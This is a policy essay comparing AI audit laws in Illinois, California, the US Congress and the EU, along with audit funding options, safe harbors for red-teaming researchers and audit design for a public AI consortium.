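The law gives developers one possible reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant in court, though it doesn't settle the case. A cautious company might pay for an audit to strengthen its defence. It might also look for the designated organisation most likely to give it a favourable result. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a landmark. That seems overstated, because no developer has to use it.

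AB 1405 will have more effect on auditors' daily work. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must first join a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars registered auditors from assessing their own work. Under a rule like that, Goodfire couldn't help OpenAI debug a training run and then audit what it had fixed. People who worked for a company on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

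The law is weaker on moves from the auditor to the company. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but can accept one the day after it ends. Legislators removed a 12-month wait that was in an earlier draft. AI companies pay very well and hire from a small pool of safety researchers, so the prospect of a job there could matter more than the size of the audit fee.

AB 1405 will also require auditors to describe what they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their access. This rule is useful because METR and Redwood weren't allowed to point out the redactions in the public summary of their tests of OpenAI's monitoring. But auditors have to give the report only to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the register, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections like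 those of financial auditors.

In MLex (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". The first audits under the Illinois law aren't due until 2028, so if she is right, companies in 2027 will be preparing for audits or volunteering for them.

### Federal plans and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to a licensed profession. Six members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

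The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of scrutiny. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year, much as in Illinois. The second level covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether these companies had kept their promises and whether their safety measures were adequate.

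Under the bill, the measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This keeps companies from setting their own standard, but it leaves a private organisation to make a largely political judgement. Two competent assessors could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether its medical benefits justify a small chance of disaster.

An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a reason to be strict, which Gujarat's auditors lacked under the old system. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient assessor might keep its licence for years before a failure exposed it. Random re-checks would catch such an assessor much sooner.

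Some companies dislike the idea. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft the bill is based on. That draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

The White House has meanwhile relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The committee resembles the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires. However, nobody can enforce the Accord in court. A signatory that dismissed an auditor after an unfavourable report would risk embarrassment and the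 president's displeasure, but it would not face a fine.

### The EU can appoint its own experts

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the developer has no say in the choice. The Commission can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the developer's documents don't show that, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert.

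The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

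These powers are stronger than anything in the American laws, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model or to do so every year, so a developer might go years without being evaluated. A code of practice that several large developers have signed partly fills this gap, because it calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, and it can do without one if it can't find anyone qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

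These are the terms of the four laws in December 2026:

| Law | Who appoints and pays | Access the developer must give | Who reads the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law or the developer's own framework |
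| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | None | Not specified | A court may take the audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified, but the audited company may pay | None | The audited company | The auditor can lose its registration for misconduct |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The model, and source code if requested | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and large fines |

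None of these laws copies Gujarat's system. The Commission's way of appointing experts comes closest, since the company can't choose them. Illinois has stronger rules on regular audits and public reports. A state could combine the two approaches fairly easily by keeping the annual audit but assigning the auditor itself.

### Other ways to pay

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, including its work on OpenAI's models, but it does accept free access and computing credits. Most non-profits would struggle to replace the $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI. METR relies mostly on donations. In 2024, the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to support large projects, raised about $17 million for it. That would pay for no more than 17 level 2 audits, and METR also has to pay for its research.

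Accepting credits is less worrying than accepting a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them. But a company can still make an assessor's work impossible by withdrawing them. Donations can also stop at short notice, and some of the biggest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has paid for a great deal of safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

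A levy on large developers would be steadier. Illinois already requires them to share the cost of administering its law. The legislature could extend that charge to cover audits, and the state could pay the auditors a fixed fee. A $1.5 million audit would be at most 0.3% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so the expense isn't a serious objection. Fees from banks have long funded the American examiners who supervise them. The state would still need staff who could tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

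Insurers might also pay the auditor. An insurer loses money if an audit is too favourable, so it has more reason than the developer to want an accurate one. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing organisation now called UL for this reason. But insurers cap their payouts, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the cap, so they would have little reason to look hard for the worst risks. Open models would be especially difficult for insurers because the developer can't control what people do with the weights.

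A consortium could budget for audits from the start. One per cent of the $0.95 billion training run in the cost calculations is $9.5 million, enough for several thorough audits. The members should hand the money to an independent trustee before training begins. If they could still withhold it after seeing a draft report, the auditor would depend on them almost as much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories.

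### Protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation need a different kind of protection. Many companies' terms forbid attempts to make a model produce harmful material, which safety researchers have to try. A company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that this threat discourages useful research even if companies rarely act on it.

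The paper proposes that AI companies offer researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it also agrees not to close their accounts for that research. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance. Researchers who lost their accounts anyway could appeal.

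*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each company for receiving the reports, and a shared centre to pass them on. The centre would help because a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others. Today a researcher who finds such a prompt may have to contact every developer separately, and some developers have no channel for receiving reports.

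Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its promise not to sue security researchers to cover some research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on safety. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agreed more broadly not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against outside evaluators who test their models under the code. This protection applies as long as the evaluators avoid things like disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A company's policy for reporting flaws can delay publication, but normally only for a limited time.

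Safe-harbor promises bind only the companies that make them. A prosecutor could still bring a case under computer-crime law, although the case would be weaker if the company had authorised the test. The promises also don't give auditors more than black-box access. Safe harbors are therefore a useful addition to compulsory audits but a poor substitute for them.

Open weights remove most of the need for these protections, as long as the licence permits the audit. But a consortium would find it harder to decide when to publish a flaw. A short delay gives the developer of a closed model time to fix it, but with an open model, a delay protects people only if defenders elsewhere can use the time. The consortium would need people who could judge case by case whether a delay would help.

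### Who could audit the consortium?

The American laws might not apply to a consortium that gives its model away. The example run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold in Illinois, but the audit rule applies only if revenue also exceeds $500 million. A consortium of ten equal members might earn almost nothing, and the members' revenue would count only if they controlled the consortium. It is unclear whether their contributions would count as the consortium's revenue. The Illinois law also defines a "person" by listing private individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a body set up by governments could fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests could also exclude the consortium.

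The EU's rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue and cover public bodies. They presume that a model may pose wide-ranging risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus's team counted 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that threshold. The example run would use fifty times the threshold, and releasing the weights wouldn't exempt it. But if the consortium were an EU Joint Undertaking, as the Centre for Future Generations recommends, the Commission would be both a member of the consortium and the authority that evaluates its model. A consortium would therefore need its own audit agreement, written into its founding contract.

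Some of the best assessors work for governments, which would have a conflict of interest if they funded the project. If the United Kingdom joined the consortium, its AI Security Institute would be judging a project that its own government had paid for. But excluding such institutes would also be a mistake. To judge whether a model adds anything dangerous, they need secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which they may have and no non-profit can see. It would be better for an institute from a country outside the consortium to test the model, or for two members' institutes to test it separately and publish any disagreement.

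International organisations have a similar arrangement for their accounts. The United Nations General Assembly appoints the heads of three countries' national audit offices to a Board of Auditors for six years. All three come from member states, but no single state controls the result, and because they can't serve consecutive terms, they can't win immediate reappointment by being agreeable. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, since nobody has compared the arrangement with an alternative, but a consortium could easily copy the long fixed term.

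If a chip maker such as Nvidia wanted a lenient test, it could influence the auditor by donating computing time instead of paying a fee, because nearly every auditor needs accelerators. A rule against financial interests, like the one in Illinois, might not clearly cover such donations. The consortium's agreement should forbid auditors to accept computing credits from any member, and should give them computing time from a reserve that the trustee controls.

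Anthropic, OpenAI and several non-profits that assess them could also have conflicts if one of the companies joined. There are so few qualified assessors that excluding everyone with a connection to any member might leave nobody. The trustee could instead publish each candidate's connections, exclude the candidates with the worst ones and choose at random from the rest. It could also hire a second team to repeat a few of the tests, without telling the first team which ones.

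Members should receive the report at the same time as the public, apart from material that would help an attacker. Otherwise a government could classify an embarrassing finding before the public sees it. Some secrecy is unavoidable if the report discusses weapons, but the auditor should be free to say which member demanded a redaction and whether the missing passage changes the conclusion.
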